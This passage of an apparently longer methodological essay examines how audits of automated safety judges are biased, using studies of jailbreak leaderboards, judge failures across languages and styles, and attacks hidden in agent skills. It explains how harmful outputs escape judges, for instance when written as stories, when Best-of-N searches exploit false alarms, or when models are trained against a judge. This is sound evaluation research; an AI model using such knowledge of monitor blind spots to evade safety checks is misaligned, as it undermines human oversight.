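| Flagged only | Yes | No, only a minimum for prevalence |
| Convenience | Only with a transport assumption | Only with a transport assumption |

Readers need to know how an audit sample was drawn before they can use it to correct an automated measurement. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested three chatbots with harmful requests in English and Hausa, and an automated judge labelled 64.8% of the 1,440 responses unsafe. Two experts labelled 270 of the responses, which the paper describes as a random sample in one place and a stratified random sample in another. Within that sample, the judge missed 26 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 10 safe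 ones, so it understated the unsafe rate by 5.9 percentage points. If the sample was simple random, adding this difference gives a corrected rate of about 71% for the full set. If it was stratified, the strata must be weighted before the correction is calculated.

The paper's "false negative rate" of 9.6% divides the 26 unsafe responses the judge missed by all 270 audited responses, instead of the usual denominator, the number of unsafe responses. The other published figures imply that about 195 of the 270 were unsafe, so the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe ones.

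### Verification bias

Medical researchers have long struggled with audits in which the verdict affects which cases get checked, because they often can't give every patient the definitive test. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of scans that look for the spread of oesophageal cancer. Doctors can biopsy a bright spot on the scan, but a clear scan shows no spot to biopsy. Verification bias is the error that results when a patient's chance of getting the definitive test depends on the result of the test under study. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a widely used correction in 1983.

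Their method amounts to weighting back. Here it is for the judge that flagged 2,000 of 100,000 transcripts, with invented audit results.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the target | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Audited | 100 | 100 |
| Audited and harmful | 95 | 5 |
| Transcripts that each audited one stands for | 20 | 980 |
| Estimated harmful transcripts in the target | 1,900 | 4,900 |

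The judge's estimated sensitivity is 28%, even though it flagged 95 of the 100 harmful transcripts in the audit. Each of the five it missed represents 980 transcripts, while each of the 95 it flagged represents only 20, so it caught an estimated 1,900 of 6,800 harmful transcripts. The same weighting raises its specificity from 95% to 99.9%.

The correction is right on average but can be very imprecise. The estimated sensitivity would be 33% if the audit had found four misses instead of five, 66% if it had found one, and 100% if it had found none. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) reports a simulated screening study of 5,000 people in which about a tenth got the definitive test, mostly those with high screening results. In five runs on the same simulated patients, a corrected measure of the test's accuracy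 ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, when the true value was 0.75. Cronin and Vickers calculated that such a study is about as precise as one with 100 fully verified patients. Auditors who want to know a judge's sensitivity should therefore use most of their labels on passed cases. In the example, the best split of 200 labels is roughly 10 flagged cases and 190 passed cases.

Begg and Greenes assumed that nothing except the test result influenced who got verified. Drawing at random within each verdict guarantees this, but reusing labels from a team's ordinary work does not. For example, staff might read passed transcripts mainly when a user complained. If 5% of the passed transcripts they read were harmful, but only 0.5% of all passed transcripts were, the judge's sensitivity would be about 80%, while weighting back would still give 28%. De Groot and colleagues point out that the assumption can't be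 tested with the data, because the data don't include unrecorded reasons for verifying a case. Verification bias is common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals that found it in 54%.

### When a large audit is worse than a small one

A convenience audit has no weights to apply, since nobody knows the chances of selection. Its defenders may hope that a large enough one will make up for this. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that shows how little size can help:

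sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and a variable that is 1 for members of the population in the sample and 0 for the rest. The identity is algebraically exact and holds for any sample, however it was chosen. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but other ways of choosing cases don't guarantee this.

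For an audit, the relevant quantity is the residual, and the left side of the identity is then the error in the difference estimator.

In the target above, the judge misses 4,900 harmful transcripts and raises 100 false alarms. The average residual is 4.8 percentage points, and σ is 0.22. Suppose a team labels 10,000 conveniently chosen transcripts and tends to pick blunt ones, so that a harmful transcript the judge missed is a third as likely to be chosen as the average transcript. The audit then contains about 163 misses, compared with about 490 in a random audit, and 10 false alarms, so its average residual is 1.5 percentage points. Adding that to the flagged share of 2% gives an estimate of 3.5% harmful transcripts, about half the true 6.8%.

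In Meng's terms, f is 0.1, so the middle factor is √(0.9/0.1), or 3. Multiplying it by ρ, which is −0.05, and by σ gives the error of −3.3 points. A random audit of about 45 transcripts would be as accurate as this audit of 10,000, even though most researchers would call a correlation of 0.05 negligible. A random audit of 200 would typically be off by about 1.5 points.

The large audit would also look far more trustworthy than it is, a problem Meng describes as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The usual 95% interval for its average residual runs from 1.3 to 1.8 points, but the true average is 4.8. If the team labelled another 10,000 transcripts in the same way, the interval would shrink further while the error stayed at 3.3 points.

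Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. For a given ρ, the error as a multiple of a random sample's standard error rises with the square root of the population size, so the problem is worse when the population is billions of conversations.

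ρ can't be calculated from an audit alone, because the audit contains only the cases that were selected. Meng suggests borrowing a plausible value from similar data whose true values later became known, as happens after an election. A team could do something similar for judges by running one random audit alongside its usual convenience audit, calculating ρ for the residual, and using it to guess how wrong later convenience audits might be. This assumes that the way the team selects cases doesn't change much.

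### The AI Security Leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the more detailed validations in AI safety. The leaderboard comes from FAR.AI, an organisation that tests AI safeguards. It measures how easily people can jailbreak leading models, that is, trick them into helping with requests they should refuse, such as how to make chemical weapons. The automated judge is GPT-5.4-mini with three sets of instructions. It scores whether a response complies, whether it addresses the request, and how much of a list of harmful details it contains. A jailbreak counts as successful only if the response meets the threshold on all three scores.

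Five members of FAR.AI's red team, who attack AI systems to find weaknesses, labelled 600 responses. They drew 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, stratified by model, dataset, type of harm and the automated judge's verdict, so that the judge had marked about half of them as successful. The other 200 were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which seldom complied. The judge's verdicts matched the final labels on 89.0% of the 600 responses, with a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a false-negative rate of 23.6%.

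This audit is much more informative than a convenience sample because cases were drawn at random within each stratum. But the published rates, 8 of 354 and 58 of 246, are raw counts that were not reweighted to match the full set of cases, so cases the judge marked as successes are probably overrepresented in the audited sample.

The size of the effect depends on how often the judge reports success in the full set of responses. Among the 400 responses from Grok and Gemini, the judge flagged 194, of which 188 were real jailbreaks. It passed the other 206, but 58 of those (28%) were also jailbreaks. If the judge flagged 10% of all responses from these models, then in every 1,000 responses it would catch 97 jailbreaks and miss 253, a false-negative rate of 72%. If it flagged 25%, the rate would be 47%. These figures ignore the other strata, but FAR.AI has the real proportions and could do the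 calculation properly.

Even a false-negative rate of 23.6% matters for the leaderboard's main result, a count of "universal" jailbreaks. To qualify, a technique must succeed on at least 75% of requests about one type of harm. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, a technique that worked every time would score about 76% and only just qualify. For biology the judge missed 33%, so a perfect technique would score 67% on average and usually fail.

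FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weakest of the four models in its headline results. Filters probably explain much of that, since both companies' systems blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model answered. The same method had found ten universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3, so the judge did not make finding them impossible. But finding none is weaker evidence where the judge misses a third of successes than where it misses a tenth.

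Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that the comparison between models is safe because the error rates are similar. The false-negative rates were close for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). No rate can be calculated for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, because the final labels include no jailbreaks of either model. The audit also has no responses from three newer models on the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. With expert guidance, FAR.AI found 385 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and none of Fable 5 or Sol, and only a drastic difference in the judge's errors could reverse that order. Still, nobody has shown that the judge would recognise a jailbroken response from Fable 5 or Sol.

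### Re-examining only the disagreements

The 89.0% agreement comes from a second round of labelling. At first, the judge and the human labels disagreed on 84 responses, which is 86.0% agreement. Reviewers then relabelled those 84 without seeing the judge's verdict or the original label, and changed 18 of the labels. This lowered the judge's false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. For GPT-5.5, the original labels included five jailbreaks, and the judge missed all five, a false-negative rate of 100%. The reviewers decided that none of the five was a jailbreak, which left no jailbreaks from which to calculate a rate.

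Hiding the verdict was good practice, but a review that reopens only disagreements can only raise agreement or leave it unchanged. The 516 agreements that nobody reopened probably include some cases where the person and the judge made the same mistake. When two people labelled the same response independently, their kappa was 0.80, which for this mixture means that they disagreed on about one response in ten. If a review of the 516 had overturned 3% of them, about 15 responses, agreement would have ended at 86.5%.

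Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, criticised its use to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia and noted that its estimates are too high even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* also found that the bias usually makes the new test look better than it is. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) singles out the practice in its discussion of inappropriate methods.

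Some medical studies now investigate disagreements without changing the results. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* used a third test on 86 disagreements, which supported the new test in 55. The researchers reclassified none of them, because they had used the third test only where the other two disagreed. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops another remedy, which is to re-examine a random sample of the agreements as well. FAR.AI could have relabelled a random 100 of its 516 agreements and multiplied the number of reversals by 5.16 to estimate the total among all 516.

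### An audit that found no misses

In *Defense-as-Skill*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) study agents that load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts. They ask whether a protective skill can stop attacks hidden in other skills. A judge reads the record of each run and decides whether the attack succeeded. For their audit, they chose equal numbers of runs judged as successes and as failures. The auditors confirmed 96% of the success verdicts and all of the failure verdicts, and the paper reports the average, 98%, as "balanced" agreement. Yang and colleagues conclude that the judge's errors in the audited runs make attacks look more successful than they were.

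The balanced figure weights successes and failures equally, but they were not equally common. With the protective skill installed, the judge counted 10.4% of attacks as successful among the types the researchers had used to develop the skill. Weighted by that rate, agreement would be 99.6%. Neither figure helps much in estimating how many successful attacks the judge missed, which is the more important question.

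Yang and colleagues warn that confirming every failure "should not be interpreted as implying zero error in the underlying population". The paper's percentages would fit an audit of 50 successes and 50 failures. If that is right, nearly 6% of the runs that the judge called failures could have been successes, even though the audit found none. The success rate with the skill installed could then be about 15%. That is still below the 48% the judge counted without the skill, so the main finding would hold, but the protection would be weaker than it looks.

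### Cases that people cannot label reliably

All these calculations treat the human label as the truth. When human readers make mistakes, judges that make the same mistakes score higher in the audit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful and the readers notice 40. A perfect judge flags all 50, and the audit counts ten of its flags as false alarms. A worse judge that flags only the 40 that the readers noticed gets a perfect score.

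A tired reader is especially likely to miss harm in a long agent transcript, where it may be one command among hundreds. The auditors in *Defense-as-Skill* knew what to look for, because each case came with a description of the attack and the evidence that would show it had worked. People who read ordinary traffic have no such description and must look for any kind of harm.

Labellers may also lack the expertise to judge whether a response is accurate. FAR.AI's labellers knew about jailbreaks but were not chemists or biologists. For technical requests, their instructions asked whether a response was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy, not whether it was accurate. A detailed recipe that wouldn't work could therefore count as a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test accuracy, and cite research suggesting that jailbroken frontier models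 keep their abilities.

Teams with few experts take a risk if they send them the flagged cases and have cheaper readers check the rest, because the two groups may not catch the same errors. De Groot and colleagues describe a study that did something similar with a physical test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test got an X-ray, while most who passed got a phone call a week or so later, which doesn't detect the same fractures. However, 181 patients who passed were also X-rayed. When de Groot and colleagues used those patients to estimate what X-rays of everyone would have shown, the share of passes that were truly free of fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted.

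For contested judgments, more expertise may not produce a single right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a rubric reasonably supports more than one verdict. Most audits make raters pick one anyway. Suppose 30 of 100 responses are ambiguous in this way, and that when forced to choose, the human raters call all 30 harmful and judge A calls them harmless. Judge A gets the other 70 right, so it agrees with the raters on 70% of responses without making a mistake. Judge B gives the same verdicts as the raters on the ambiguous cases but gets 15 of the clear ones wrong, so it agrees on 85%, and an auditor who selects by agreement will choose it over judge A.

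Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings. The method shows which cases are ambiguous, but anyone who needs a single rate of harm still has to decide how to count them. If 20 of the 100 responses are clearly harmful and 30 could reasonably be judged either way, the rate can be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

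### Auditing the hard cases

People most want an automated judge where human labelling is slow, expensive or unreliable, and those are the cases they are least likely to audit. If the cases that are hard for people are also hard for the judge, the audit will overstate the judge's accuracy. It could also understate it, since a program doesn't get tired reading a long log. An audit of easy cases can't show which is happening. If people can label only 80% of the cases and the judge is right on 95% of those, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%. Reweighting the labelled cases doesn't help, because it requires every case to have some chance of being labelled (the overlap condition).

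Many hard cases can be made easier to label at extra expense, most directly by using a panel of experts. FAR.AI had two outside specialists review each of its 180 technical requests. The specialists mostly agreed, but on chemistry and explosives they partly disagreed about whether requests were feasible and clearly harmful. A panel would have much more to disagree about in a full response or a day-long agent run than in a single request.

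Another option is assisted labelling, in which a model searches a long transcript and points a person to the suspicious parts. Someone who would never have found one bad command among 300 may recognise it at once when shown it. But the assistant and the judge may overlook the same things, particularly if they are versions of the same model. If they do, the person labels the transcript harmless, and the audit records the judge's miss as a correct verdict. A team can check for this by having people read a few randomly chosen transcripts in full without help, though that requires the long reading the assistant was supposed to spare them.

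In planted cases, researchers create the harmful behaviour themselves, so they can check whether the judge finds it without needing a reader to establish the truth. This measures the judge's sensitivity to the kinds of harm the researchers thought of and managed to produce, which may be more obvious than harm that occurs naturally. It does not estimate how common harm is.

Choosing which planted cases to keep can also introduce verification bias. To build the *Defense-as-Skill* dataset, one agent hid an attack in a skill, another ran the skill, and an automated judge assessed whether the attack had worked. Yang and colleagues kept only the attacks that the judge marked as successful. If the judge missed a successful attack, the first agent rewrote it or, after enough attempts, the researchers dropped it. The dataset therefore favours attacks whose success an automated judge can detect.

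## How judge error changes across models, attacks, subjects and styles

Researchers have tested whether a judge errs in the same way across models, attacks, subjects, languages and writing styles by having people label some outputs of each kind and comparing the judge's errors. The errors usually differ, but the size of the difference depends a great deal on how the researchers chose the outputs.

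### A result near chance

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, concluded that judges of jailbreaks do only slightly better than chance. They took 100 random requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used five attacks to try to make four open models comply, ranging in size from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B. The simplest attack sent the plain request many times, while another, Best-of-N, made up to 10,000 varied attempts at each request. People graded the outputs from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything from 3 up counted as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 outputs itself and used the labelling service Labelbox for another 4,272.

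The team then compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and a classifier released with HarmBench. They used 2,746 of the outputs, chosen so that half of those from each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% from Gemma 27B. Each combination averaged about 137 outputs, so that gap is only about two standard errors.

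A judge can misclassify many outputs just because its cut-off is in the wrong place. To rule that out, Schwinn and colleagues also calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen harmful output a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

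*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that 1,437 of its labeled outputs (78%) were harmful and 5,205 (22%) were harmless, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also says that higher grades were rarer. (The paper once gives the total as 6,442, but its two batches of labels add up to 6,642, which is also the figure on its ICML conference page.) The discrepancy matters because another judge had flagged all of these outputs as harmful. That judge was wrong about 78% of them if the counts are right, and about 22% if the percentages are.

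### What the filter did

The other judge was StrongREJECT, and people labelled only the outputs it flagged. Schwinn and colleagues chose this design to save money, because most jailbreak attempts fail and labellers would otherwise have spent nearly all their time confirming refusals. But the design makes the study a flagged-only audit, which introduces verification bias, and any judge that resembles StrongREJECT will look useless in it.

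Suppose attacks produce 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are harmful, and the StrongREJECT judge flags 450 of the harmful outputs and 450 harmless ones. It is right on 95% of all outputs. If people label only the 900 flagged outputs, and someone uses those labels to test an exact copy of StrongREJECT, the copy flags all 900 and is right on 450, so its accuracy on the labeled outputs is 50%.

The filter alone doesn't explain the low scores, because a judge whose mistakes were independent of StrongREJECT's would still do well on those 900 cases. The scores show that the four judges could seldom distinguish StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false alarms, but they don't measure how accurate the judges were on everything the attacks produced.

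A judge can look much better or worse depending on which cases are used to test it. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* tested an automated scorer that looked for invented facts in chatbot answers. The scorer's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are right), was 0.67 on 550 responses that included extra difficult ones and 0.92 on 288 responses spread evenly over models and prompts. The reference labels came from another language model.

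For *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), the first author labelled all 1,040 outputs that one attack got from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, whether or not any judge had flagged them, and found 48 to be harmful. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48, a sensitivity of only 56%, and wrongly flagged 6 other outputs. It was still right on 97% of the outputs, but a judge that flagged nothing would have been right on 95%. Across the eight judges compared in the study, kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81.

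Much of *A Coin Flip for Safety* holds up even though its human labels cover only outputs that StrongREJECT flagged. Researchers normally count a judge's flags as successful attacks, and people checked these flags directly, so the labels are good evidence of how often StrongREJECT's flags were right for a given model and attack. They also show that running one of the other judges over the flagged outputs would be a poor way to remove the false alarms. The differences between models and attacks are probably real, though StrongREJECT may have filtered each model's outputs differently. The general claim that judges are close to guessing in adversarial evaluations does not hold up, and the labels can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed.

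Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions. The labellers counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked. According to Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier looks for an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, which is a stricter standard.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest that researchers use a reduced benchmark containing the 41 behaviours on which the judges did best. This restriction raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from a starting figure given as 57% in the paper's text and 53% in a caption. Part of the gain is probably luck, because the team chose the behaviours using the same labels it used to measure accuracy, with only about 27 outputs for each behaviour. The reduced benchmark also drops the subjects on which judges most need checking.

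### Style and type of judge

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 human-labelled outputs, half of them harmful, keeping the content the same but changing the style. Each output was rewritten as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful outputs in their original form and 18 when they were stories, so its false-negative rate rose from 12% to 36%. On the stories, ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35 and WildGuard's from 1 to 6, while Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer but raised more false alarms. All four judges did slightly better on the lists.

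Fifty harmful outputs is a small sample, but twelve extra misses on the same content are hard to explain by chance. An audit of plain answers would therefore overstate this classifier's sensitivity on a model that answers in stories. To compare similar outputs, an analyst would have to include style among the features.

Different types of judge can give very different rates for the same outputs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three general chat models prompted to act as judges, using 596 human-labelled outputs. The classifier had a sensitivity of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835. The chat models had precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their sensitivity was 0.65 for Phi-3.5-mini, 0.17 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.06 for Qwen2.5-3B.

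People had labelled about 45% of these outputs as harmful. Based on Gao's figures, the attack success rate would be 53% with the classifier as judge, 36% with Phi-3.5-mini, 8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 3% with Qwen2.5-3B. This comparison favours the classifier, because the outputs come from the set its developers used to validate it. The chat models were also small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so the result is little evidence of how a large current model with a careful rubric would perform. In Wan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o with written criteria was the judge closest to the human labels.

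Gao, like Schwinn and colleagues, corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. For the classifier, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-3B, it lowers the rate from 3% to 2.7%, further from the true rate. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful outputs that the judge missed. Gao acknowledges that it doesn't help when a judge has low sensitivity.

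Four of these studies tested the HarmBench classifier and got very different results. Some of the figures below are calculated from counts or rates in the studies.

| Study | Outputs | Share harmful | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 from the classifier's own validation set | 45% | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 in their original style | 50% | 88% | 78% | 83% |
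| Eiras and colleagues | The same 100 rewritten as stories | 50% | 64% | 86% | 75% |
| Wan and colleagues | All 1,040 from one attack | 5% | 56% | 99% | 97% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Flagged by StrongREJECT, then balanced | 50% | Not reported | Not reported | 45% and 58% in two conditions |

The classifier had its highest accuracy in the study where it missed the largest share of harmful outputs, because few of that study's outputs were harmful. Some of the variation in sensitivity may come from the human labels, since each study had its own labellers and rubric. The two rows from Eiras and colleagues are the cleanest comparison, because only the style differs between them.

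### Subjects, attacks and languages

Most of the classifier's misses in Wan and colleagues' study came from one model and one subject. It missed 16 of the 26 harmful outputs from Llama 3 but 5 of the 22 from Llama 2. Fourteen of those 16 misses were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

By one measure, Llama 2 looked more vulnerable than Llama 3, with a success rate of 4.4% against 1.9%. OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, mostly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or weapons. By the human labels, the two models were about equal, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The moderation tool's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so a researcher relying on it could have reported with some confidence a difference that people reading the same outputs did not find.

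In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran Garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for security weaknesses, on three models. They compared the verdicts of Garak's own checks, which are mostly simple rules such as searching for refusal phrases, with those of Grok 4.1. In 22 of 25 attack categories, the two disagreed on more than 5% of outputs, the researchers' threshold for calling a category unreliable. In six categories, they disagreed on more than half. Across categories, the disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97%.

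When Grok and Garak's rules disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Erez and colleagues therefore had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the 22 categories. It agreed with Grok on 89% of outputs and with Garak's rules on 72%, though the rules did better in four categories. GPT-5.2 and Grok agreed on 74% of outputs for attacks that disguise text in an encoding and 95% for requests to write malware. To check GPT-5.2, one of the researchers labelled 200 outputs and agreed with it on 93%. Seven of the 14 disagreements were false alarms in two categories.

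Erez and colleagues conclude that a judge's uncertainty depends more on the type of attack than on the model under test, because the error bars for each attack are equally wide for all three models. But they calculated each width from the judge's agreement rate for that attack. If they pooled the models to get that rate, as their description suggests, the widths had to be the same for all three.

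The wording of a prompt may also affect judge error. The scorer in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* graded answers under six prompt conditions, including one that asked a model to reconsider and one that claimed authority. Its false-positive rate was 2.6% (1 of 38 answers) under one condition and 33.3% (7 of 21) under another, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

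The broadest evidence on how judge error varies by language comes from a joint exercise by government AI institutes, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The institutes tested two open models in ten languages and had people check one judge's verdicts in each. The judge and the people disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the most common type of disagreement, the judge rated a response acceptable even though it gave harmful information after an opening warning.

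Japanese has far more written material for training models than Kiswahili, yet the judge did worse in Japanese. This doesn't prove that Kiswahili is easier to judge. Most languages were each labelled by a different institute, usually with few people and little cross-checking, so a strict group of labellers could produce a high disagreement rate. The mix of prompts also differed between languages. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested them, but the Cantonese test didn't include any.

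*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that researchers tend to trust judges too much and widely rely on a single one. Neither an audit in English nor an average across all ten languages would have revealed the 18.9% disagreement in Japanese.

### When the model under test changes

Developers often keep the same judge while they improve the model it grades. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied how this affects the judge's error. Three language models judged attempts by 35 coding agents at 250 software problems. Automated tests had already established whether each attempt worked, but the judges did not see the results. Among failed attempts at the same problem, the judges accepted more of those from stronger agents. Li found the same pattern across eight versions of a different agent, where the rank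 correlation between a version's success rate and the judges' rate of false acceptance averaged 0.94.

A plausible explanation is that a strong agent's failures look more like successes. Another possibility is that the tests sometimes reject good work, and do so more often for strong agents. No independent human review has settled this. If the first explanation is right and also applies to harmful behaviour, an unchanged judge could miss more of that behaviour as models improve. This is a guess, because Li's data are about whether code works.

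Correcting for the judge's errors with labels from the previous version made the estimates less accurate. Across Li's 20 pairs of old and new versions, estimates from uncorrected verdicts were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while estimates corrected with the old version's error rates were off by 19.5. Some of that increase is noise, which the Rogan–Gladen correction magnifies.

Further training can also change how accurately a judge scores a model's answers. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless instructions. The share of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests that the judge Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. To check how much of the rise was real, three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one training run without knowing which model had written them. The rise in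 that run was 14.1 points by the judge's labels, but 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points by the three readers' labels.

The model became less safe in Korean, but probably by less than the judge indicated. Qwen3Guard also flagged the model's Korean answers to harmless questions 5.5 percentage points more often after fine-tuning, which suggests that it was partly reacting to a new writing style. Human readers disagreed too, and one of the researchers, also reading blind, found no clear rise in unsafe answers.

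### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Teams without enough human labels sometimes run several judges and trust the verdicts they agree on. This works well if the judges make unrelated mistakes. Three judges that are each wrong on 10% of outputs would all be wrong on only 0.1%. But if half of each judge's mistakes come from outputs that fool all three, all three will be wrong on at least 5%.

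In practice, judges share many mistakes. In the experiment in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set. A standard formula converts the overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives 3.5 for a panel of ten, and reports that varying the judges' model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Neither experiment was about harmful outputs.

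Schwinn and colleagues found a similar overlap in the errors of safety judges. On some behaviours, their four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Judges that were right on 51% to 59% of outputs overall were right on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that all the others got wrong. Mistaken human labels could explain part of the overlap, because a wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong. Filtering the outputs may also have contributed, since it selected ones that had already fooled one judge.

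Combining judges doesn't always beat picking the best one. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models matched their checking model on 88.1% of outputs, while the best of the three matched it on 89.3%.

Agreement between judges is more trustworthy on easy cases. In Wan and colleagues' study, all eight judges rated 918 of the 1,040 outputs safe. At most three of those were harmful by the human labels, because Llama Guard 3, one of the judges, missed only three harmful outputs. Most of the 918 must have been plain refusals. The judges disagreed on 112 outputs, which included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. A team that can label only a few outputs could learn a lot by labelling such disagreements, as long as it also labelled a random sample of the agreements.

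### Outputs chosen by the judge's own score

All the changes so far come from the outputs or their setting. A judge's error also changes when someone uses its scores to decide which outputs count. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, and an attacker makes 10,000 attempts at one request. Even if the model never produces anything harmful, the judge will flag about ten outputs. The chance of at least one false flag is

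1 − 0.999^10,000 = 99.995%.

Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts, so this attack would almost certainly count.

If the team checked 200 harmless outputs in an ordinary audit, it would have an 82% chance of seeing no false alarms. The chance of at least one false success over 10,000 attempts would stay below 5% only if the judge wrongly flagged no more than about five in a million harmless outputs.

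The calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over requests, which they may not be. If the judge flagged 10% of the harmless outputs for 1% of requests and none for the rest, the average rate would still be 0.1%, but only that 1% of requests could produce a false success. An audit therefore needs to measure how the false alarm rate varies between requests as well as its average.

Best-of-N, the attack that makes thousands of attempts, exploits false alarms in this way without anyone intending it. In the comparison that Schwinn and colleagues highlight, it had the highest success rate of the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the precision of its flags. The filter doesn't affect this result, because precision depends only on flagged outputs, which are the ones people labelled. The corrected rates may still be too low, because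 they leave out any harmful outputs that the judge missed.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request rather than stopping at the first. If one flag in five is right, a single flag gives a 20% chance that the attack worked, while ten give an 89% chance that at least one is right. The 89% figure assumes that the flags are right or wrong independently, but a judge that misinterprets the request could be wrong about all ten.

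Some attacks use a judge's scores to guide their search. JailJudge's lowest AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.48, was for one of these attacks, though one figure for one judge is weak evidence. Schwinn and colleagues also report that human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as attacks progressed, but they looked only at outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged. An attack could produce many more harmful outputs as it progressed without making the average flagged output more harmful.

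Training a model against a judge is also a form of selection, spread over many small updates. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are harmful, 90 of them blunt and 10 written as stories. The judge catches 90% of the blunt ones and half of the stories, so its sensitivity is 86%. The developer then penalises flagged outputs in training, which reduces the blunt harmful outputs from 90 to 9 but leaves the 10 stories. The judge now catches about 13 of the 19 harmful outputs, so its sensitivity has fallen to 69%.

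In this example, training reduced the true rate of harm from 10% to 1.9%. But the measured rate is only 1.3%, and correcting it with the judge's old sensitivity of 86% raises it only to 1.5%. If the developer kept training until the judge flagged nothing, the measured rate would be zero however many harmful stories remained.

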